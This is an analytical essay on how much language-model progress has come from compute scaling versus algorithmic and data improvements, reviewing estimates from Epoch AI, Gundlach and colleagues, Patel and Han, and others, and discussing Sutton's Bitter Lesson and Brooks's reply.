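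Researchers disagree about how much compute mixture-of-experts saves and whether the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a constant gain of about 2x. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a gain of more than 7x for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, based on a study of over 300 trained models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also cites an estimate of 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP, from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*. Both higher estimates rise with compute, which makes a growing gain more likely than a constant one, but they are too far apart to support a precise forecast.

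Filtering means removing low-quality text before training. Data is an input, which is a reason to count filtering as scaling, but filtering reduces the amount of data, and the filter is often itself a trained classifier. Byrnes classifies filtering under data, while Epoch AI counts it as software progress, along with the Transformer and reasoning models. Filtering is easy to classify by the kind of change it makes, because the model learns the same thing in the same way from better-selected text.

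The gain from better training data is hard to measure. Loss depends on the text being predicted, so we can't tell which collection is better by comparing the losses of models trained on different ones. Patel and Han instead scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on these than models trained on a simpler collection of web pages. A test of legal or programming knowledge might have reversed the order.

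The gain from filtering may also shrink as compute grows. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that filtering helps at small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han offer the plausible explanation that a small model has too little capacity to waste on low-quality text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model must be trained on it dozens of times. If this is right, f(C) eventually falls below 1, and a filter that improves a university's model would make OpenAI's worse.

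### Reasoning models

Reasoning models count as both scaling and innovation when judged by their inputs. Reinforcement learning turns a language model into a reasoning model by training it to reach answers that pass a check, instead of to predict text. This training takes a lot of compute, and so do the long answers the model then gives.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That figure leaves out the extra compute needed for every answer. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with scale, though Forethought expects it to grow. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts therefore gets plenty of reward to learn from, while one that solves it once in a million gets almost none. Small models also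 tend to stop improving at a much lower level. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work when it did partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward.

Byrnes doubts that efficiency is the right measure for reasoning training, which he groups with changes that are important but can't really be quantified as compute savings. One commenter disagreed, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. That comparison works for tasks both models can do. But the same commenter described advanced mathematics as far out of reach for models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and for such tasks there may be no finite amount of extra pretraining that would match reasoning training.

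Reasoning models are a new concept when classified by kind, because the training target changed. Developers stopped relying on the prediction of human text as the main way to make models better at hard problems. That change determines the classification, even though reinforcement learning is decades old and the network is still a Transformer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly separates innovations that shift the curve from those that shift the paradigm. The new paradigm then gave developers something else to scale. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving as compute at the time of use rises far beyond the most they used per task in training.

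### An attempt to sort innovations by experiment

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to establish which innovations depend on scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at high compute but has little effect, or even does harm, at low compute. They estimated gains from published results, then ran their own tests on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

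Each model trained on web text for 50,000 steps. The researchers changed one thing at a time and counted how many steps the altered model needed to match the unaltered model's final loss, so a model that needed 25,000 steps had a gain of 2. If the altered model never matched that loss, they used its own best loss as the target and compared how quickly the two models reached it.

| Innovation | Label | Gain from published results | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
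|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not run | not run |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7–11 | not run | not run |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention calculation share stored data) | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
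| Rotary position embeddings (a way to represent the order of tokens) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data around inside the chip) | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent innovations together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Counting calculations can miss savings in training time. FlashAttention's gain by that measure is about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

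Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the most powerful innovations tend to be compute-dependent, but that compute-independent ones would allow some progress even if compute stopped growing. Their experiments give this only modest support. They didn't include the Transformer or mixture-of-experts, so the classification of the two biggest innovations relies entirely on other people's results. The combined gain from the "independent" innovations also fell by almost half at the larger size, when it should have stayed constant. With only two sizes tested, the drop could be a trend or noise.

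The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both ended with a lower loss than the unaltered model (3.418 and 3.535, against 3.542). Their gains should therefore be at least 1 under the paper's formula, but the paper reports gains just below 1. If the losses are correct, these two innovations improved with scale more than the table shows, which would strengthen the paper's case.

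Whether an innovation counts as compute-dependent also depends on the definition. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the same project but calls an innovation compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" as scale grows. The Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments fits this description, because it was already well ahead at tiny sizes and then pulled further ahead. Yet Josephson treats it as the main example of a compute-dependent innovation. Asking how f changes with C is clearer than sorting innovations into two categories.

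### One name for unlike things

Byrnes has a broader complaint, which is that people speak of "algorithmic progress" in language models as if it were one thing. He divides it into five:

- improvements to the learning algorithm itself, such as the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and mixture-of-experts;
- techniques that let a model work with much longer texts;
- optimisations for particular chips and a particular training set-up, such as FlashAttention;
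- better data, including examples written by paid experts and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output;
- changes that don't fit a measure of efficiency, such as reasoning training, image input and the use of tools.

These can't all continue in the same way. Optimisation has a limit, because a company can't use more than 100% of its chips or store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes thinks it might make a careless first version 20 times as efficient, but he doesn't think it can multiply efficiency by another ten every two years. Distillation can keep improving small models only while someone keeps training better large models for them to learn from.

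Byrnes uses this to argue that three similar-looking figures measure different things. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Byrnes argues that the last figure measures the cost of running models, which falls mainly because of distillation. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains that would also show up as more compute or better chips, as in the example of the company that climbs back to 60%.

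He objects to Epoch AI's figure because an algorithm's measured advantage can depend on scale. If the field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025, a measurement against the LSTM would show seven years of algorithmic progress with no new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then only scales it up. The model's efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Epoch AI now accepts that scaling up a handful of innovations may explain much of the progress it measured.

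Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his categories overlap more than he would like. A commenter pointed out that synthetic data comes from algorithms, and that the tasks used in reinforcement learning would be useless without the algorithm that learns from them. But the objection to a single growth rate still stands, because a figure that mixes new inventions with the growing benefit from old ones can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

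### Which distinction the debate needs

The gain from a scale-dependent innovation depends on both the idea and the compute. In the invented example, method B's gain rises from 20 to 200 when compute for the old method rises from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain would not exist without the idea, and it would have stayed at 20 without the extra compute. Any rule for dividing the extra factor of ten between the idea and the compute is a convention. The same is true of the Transformer if its advantage keeps growing, and probably of reasoning models.

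Improving a known approach is still different from finding a new one, because the difference lies in what researchers choose to work on. A laboratory can tell whether a project would make its next Transformer cheaper or replace the Transformer, even if both kinds of project need large experiments. The claim that scaling displaces new ideas depends on this distinction. Scaling gives developers a strong reason to fund better data filters and better mixtures of experts, since these make the next training run more productive. If scaling crowds out anything, it is work on approaches that would not help with the next run.

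The opposing claim, that new ideas depend on scale, is about how f changes with C. The gain from a better recipe can stay fairly steady, as it roughly does for layer normalisation, or grow with C, as it does for the Chinchilla rule. The gain from a new concept could in principle do either. People who hope for breakthroughs in a field short of compute would most like to find a new concept with a large gain at every scale. None of the innovations above is known to be one, although a few examples from language models can't show that none exists.

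## How much past progress came from compute, algorithms and data

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT (2024) estimated that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Nearly all later work on this question either builds on or disputes the 22,000-fold estimate.

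Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to counting doublings. Compute doubled about 20 times, and better algorithms were worth another 14.4 doublings, so compute accounts for about 58% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues restate the comparison with compute growing by seven orders of magnitude, which would raise its share to about 62%.

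### An estimate made by subtraction

Nobody observed a 22,000-fold gain directly. Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 models on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and other standard texts, and fitted a scaling law with the date added:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. A, B, α and β play the same role as in an ordinary scaling law. The new constants, a and b, describe how much more effective each parameter and each token becomes every year. If b were 0.7, for example, one token would be as useful as two tokens were a year earlier.

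The researchers knew each model's size (N) and how much text it was trained on (D), so they could work out how much of the improvement came from increasing the two. They counted the rest as algorithmic progress. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way. They take the growth in output, subtract what extra labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder the Solow residual.

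The remainder, which is credited to algorithms, includes new kinds of network, better training methods, cleaner text, and perhaps ways of running the tests that make models look better. Ho and colleagues say they can't separate better data from better use of data, so their "algorithms" category includes the quality of the data, while the quantity counts towards compute.

The estimate is also very uncertain. In the paper's preferred fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that compute would fall about 340-fold at the slow end and about 100 million-fold at the fast end. If the compute used grew a million-fold over the same period, it could account for anywhere from 43% to 70% of the progress.

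Ho and colleagues also estimated each factor's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. Scaling's share ranged from about 59% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to about 95% of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2. These shares differ from the 58% above partly because they divide up the fall in perplexity instead of counting doublings.

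Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the subtraction formula assumes all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit will count some of the improvement from algorithms as an effect of data and underestimate algorithmic progress. It will overestimate algorithmic progress if good algorithms instead allow a laboratory to manage with less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year and got estimates of 16.5% and 93%, respectively.

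Which case is closer to the truth is hard to know, but Whitfill offers some evidence. In controlled experiments, loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap between the exponents to the size of the models in their dataset.

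Ninefold is probably too large a correction. Dividing the whole estimated growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over ten years, which is less than even small experiments find for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. But the objection applies to nearly every estimate that infers progress from models that companies chose to build. Experiments avoid it because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

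### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain as the combined effect of individual improvements. In what researchers call an ablation experiment, they started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

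| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each step of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embeddings instead of the original Transformer's method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the network, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
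| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than twofold, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, they found that the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older version, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. When the switch from the LSTM is included, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate gains.

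They explain the shortfall by comparing a Transformer to a car. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't designed to work with it. Swapping one old component into a modern Transformer may hurt performance in the same way, and so exaggerate how much the new component contributed when developers first adopted it.

Some changes were too difficult to test in models this small, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts, up to 3-fold for better datasets, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total gain was about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the gain Ho and colleagues had inferred from the historical record.

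Scale could account for most of that gap, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The benefit of the later refinements grows little. Reversing four of them lowered the Transformer's scaling exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
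|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Tested refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88% of the total. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from all these algorithms at perhaps 20-fold. Moore's law, under which chips double in power every two years, would give a 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade, so someone training small models would have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

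The 3,360-fold figure is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The difference could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations that nobody tested, or errors in either calculation. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

The extrapolation requires the curves to hold over several orders of magnitude of compute beyond the data, because the final experiments took three days on eight chips and used models of under 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tested the extrapolation by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000. When they changed the exponents without fixing the curves at a measured point, the total ranged from 17 to more than 2 million.

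The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the estimated total, because it held in all of these tests. Its main weakness is that better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite SGD as a precedent. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse for training Transformers than Adam, the family of methods that includes AdamW, but a later study found settings that almost closed the gap.

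The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. It explains well how pretraining could have become thousands of times more efficient with only a few important inventions, but it doesn't show how much of the progress since then has come from the same source.

### Progress against one baseline and none against another

Gundlach and colleagues' developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then only adds compute. Scale dependence also explains how this developer can gain 63% a year measured against an LSTM and nothing measured against an ordinary Transformer. The table shows the calculation, using an invented starting advantage of 1,000 over the LSTM and compute growth of 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models.

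| Year | Compute used | Compute an ordinary Transformer would need | Gain over it | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 2 | 6,700 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 2 | 44,700 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 137.8 | 2 | 298,000 | 4,330 |

Nobody invents anything after year 0. The ordinary Transformer keeps pace because it improves with scale at the same rate as the developer's model. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it needs an ever larger multiple of the developer's compute to reach the same result.

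The historical figures may hide the same pattern. Efficiency rose 3,360-fold over 11 years, or about 2.1-fold a year. If the extrapolation is right, most of that gain came from developers applying more and more compute to a design from 2017, rather than from constant invention.

### How much came from data

Better data may also explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues that it accounts for a large part of recent gains. His main example compares two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that people use to judge models.

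Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so Millidge compares it to a child coached from birth for one kind of exam. On this view, some of the measured progress is real improvement at useful tasks, and some comes from training on material that resembles the test. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and that as far as he can tell, most of it came from large AI laboratories.

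Gundlach and colleagues' study can't settle this, because it measures progress by loss on a fixed kind of text. Training on worked mathematics problems may make a model much better at mathematics while barely helping it predict web pages. One co-author, replying to readers of Millidge's essay, said they did not claim that data explained the study's 6.5-fold gap.

Millidge proposed training an old and a new architecture on old and new data, using the same compute each time, to see which change matters more. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb,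 a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

They trained models on combinations of these datasets and recipes at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens in each case. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times more compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times more. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

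Patel and Han report that improvements to the recipe and the data hardly interact. A model that adds an effect for each explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, at a slightly lower level of compute. But their figures for compute savings suggest more overlap. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the network, so multiplying separately measured gains can overstate the combined gain.

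The result applies most clearly to small models that answer fairly easy questions in English. Even the largest runs used about a millionth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that frontier models used in 2024. The gain from filtering may shrink as models grow, which would make data look less important, and some changes to the network matter mainly at larger scales or with longer texts. Patel and Han also kept the tokeniser the same, adjusted few training settings other than the learning rate, and did not count improvements that make models cheaper to run. They expect the true uncertainty about the model recipes to be larger than their error bars.

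Other omissions could make the experiment understate data's contribution. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so the experiment measures the gains from using existing text better. It leaves out writing by paid experts, synthetic data, and the tasks developers create for reinforcement learning. These are some of the most expensive kinds of data that laboratories now use, and nobody outside the laboratories has measured how much progress they account for.

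The contribution of synthetic data is hard to measure even in principle, because another model often has to produce the data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This is a more than thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency only if we leave out the compute used to train BERT. Researchers usually leave it out, so some of the progress they attribute to better data or algorithms comes from compute used earlier on other models.

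### Estimates that include newer models

Most of the experiments so far use small models and cover only pretraining. To study the systems people use, researchers have to rely on the historical record, which has the problems Whitfill describes.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale follows a simple rule:

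capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama models, which come in families of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Across three families, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

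That figure has a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from four models in each family. The first two Llama generations imply gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. If they follow the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40.

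The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so better algorithms and data account for a little over half of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for progress at fixed compute, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. The calculation also assumes that k never changes, so it can't account for new methods that make extra compute more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest the Transformer did.

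A simpler approach is to track how much training it takes to reach one modest, fixed target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, but the two figures measure different things. The first is based on training time and loss, while Patel and Han's is based on calculations and benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller measure would have to include performance on real tasks and the effect of scale.

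Epoch AI reviewed published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining and found that their error bars together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Comparing two models released close together can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

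The Epoch AI author, who also led the 2024 and 2025 estimates, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute would account for about 41% of progress on a log scale at the central estimate, 70% if efficiency grows 2-fold and 29% if it grows 50-fold. The author says the best guess might change from day to day, so it seems wise to treat these shares as provisional.

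He also doubts that new algorithms alone could make models 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs are recognisably similar. Epoch AI thinks better data and the growing benefit of a few scale-dependent innovations both played a large part, but it isn't sure that they fully explain the gains.

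### Why no single percentage can be right

Better measurements would narrow these ranges, but they would not give one correct figure for compute's share of progress. When an idea helps more at larger scale, that share depends on whether we count the idea or the added compute first.

To illustrate with Gundlach and colleagues' figures, suppose we start with an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP and end with 2023 methods and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Compute grows 1.3 million-fold. Switching to the new methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 20 at the starting scale and by 3,360 at the final one. An LSTM would therefore need about 4.4 billion times the original compute to match the final result.

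| Order of counting | Credit to compute | Credit to new methods | Compute's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows first, then methods change | 1.3 million | 3,360 | 63% |
| Methods change first, then compute grows | 220 million | 20 | 87% |

Both rows use the same measurements of the same history. They differ because a factor of 168 (3,360 divided by 20) appears only when the new methods and the extra compute are combined. That factor is credited to the methods in the first row and to compute in the second. Shapley values would split it evenly, putting compute's share at 75%.

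The share also depends on which kind of progress we ask about. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the industry, advantages particular to one developer, and the remaining differences between individual models.

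They then used the same data to study how the best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, and how developers made smaller and smaller models that could still score at least 15%. The table gives the contributions in log-odds, a scale that accounts for scores being capped at 100%.

| Contribution | Raising the best score | Reaching 15% with a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
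| Progress shared across the industry | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute explains more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models. For small models, compute's contribution is negative, because developers cut compute about 50-fold and made up the difference with better methods. Across the 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models and had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind the largest commercial models. When they dropped those estimates, scaling remained the main source of frontier gains.

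Even among fixed targets, the choice of target can make algorithmic progress look slow or fast. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best results at the time, it halved every three weeks.

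## The argument that scale has been the main driver

The estimates of how much progress came from compute cover little more than a decade, but the best-known argument for scale draws on 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes from this history that general methods that use a lot of computation end up far ahead of the alternatives. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, writes that the essay has become "biblical text" among people who build large language models, and that they ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from added computation without further work.

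### Sutton's premises

Sutton's argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a research project.
2. Building human knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
3. Two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. In search, a system works through many possible actions and their consequences. In learning, it adjusts itself using data or experience.
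4. Researchers could combine the two approaches but tend not to. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

If all four are true, the general methods eventually perform better, even when they start out much worse. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers see a cruder method outperform the one they believed in.

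Sutton's argument is more about which inventions last than about whether scaling matters more than innovation, since search and learning methods have to be invented too. For his history to show that scale has been the main driver, the winning methods must have succeeded mostly because of compute that became available later.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue used massive, deep search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But Michael Nielsen, a self-described "non-expert outsider", points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue also contained a lot of human chess knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chips and judged them by roughly 8,000 features. Many of these came from experts' analysis of games that earlier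 versions had lost. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. The Deep Blue team considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

DeepMind's AlphaZero fits Sutton's pattern better. Two decades after Deep Blue, it learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and it soon played better than any human. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If so, the general method beats built-in knowledge only when there is enough compute. Sutton says the general method wins "ultimately", and Nielsen asks whether that means in 5, 20 or 100 years, which matters to anyone planning research for the next decade.

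Computer Go followed a similar course about 20 years behind chess. Programmers first used human knowledge of the game to reduce the need for search, but Sutton says this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Programs also learned from self-play to estimate which positions were likely to lead to a win. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, as in some sense a scaled-up version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon, but adds that it needed an innovation in how it searched.

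Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Some teams programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unobserved states and estimate how likely each state is to produce each sound. These statistical methods won, though they needed much more computation. Deep learning, which uses even less built-in knowledge and far more data, has since replaced them. So a general learning method can also fall behind when researchers find another that makes better use of compute.

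Vision programs once looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that people had chosen. Modern networks learn their own features and perform much better. In all four fields, systems that relied on hand-built knowledge fell behind. The reason is harder to identify, because the systems that overtook them usually had both a new method and more compute.

Sutton also chose fields in which general methods eventually succeeded. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He adds that better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than Moore's law to progress in factoring large integers. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples as not AI problems amounts to defining AI as whatever human understanding handles badly.

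Machine learning has exceptions too. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable when researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. That restriction seems sensible, and the lesson would still apply to language, since nobody has written down the rules for a good conversation. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70.

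### Brooks's reply

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that AI still depends on human ingenuity, which has only moved to other parts of the work. One of his examples is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. People designed it to apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so that it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

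People also put ingenuity into the data. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network couldn't reliably work out an object's real colour from the pixels in a camera image. Developers might fix this with an enormous set of labelled images, but Brooks argues that they would still be building in knowledge about colour, through the labels.

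Brooks's point about convolution has held up poorly. Gwern Branwen notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that Transformers could already compete with the best specialised image systems when trained at large enough scale. Brooks looks more right about data than he did in 2019. In the small-model experiments with recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, better data brought about two-thirds of the combined gain, and people had to collect that data and decide how to filter it.

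Sutton still sees a need for invention, saying on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. A rule about rooks helps one program play chess, whereas a better network design can help with thousands of tasks and may help more as compute grows. Brooks is right that compute isn't enough by itself, but this does little to undermine Sutton's advice about where to apply ingenuity. It does make it harder to credit progress to scale alone, because buying more chips for an older network wouldn't have produced the Transformer's steeper scaling curve.

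### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

Sutton says general methods win because of Moore's law, or more broadly because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Brooks objected that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching from one year to twenty. AI chips have improved much faster than that. At the recent rate, their performance per dollar doubles about every 21 months.

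Yet cheaper chips matter far less than rising budgets, as the table shows by extending Epoch AI's growth rates over five years.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a frontier training run | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |
| Compute per dollar (the remainder) | 1.43-fold | 6-fold |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 3,125-fold |

On a log scale, spending accounts for about 78% of the growth. A lab with a fixed budget would need more than 22 years to achieve the increase that the current trend would produce in five.

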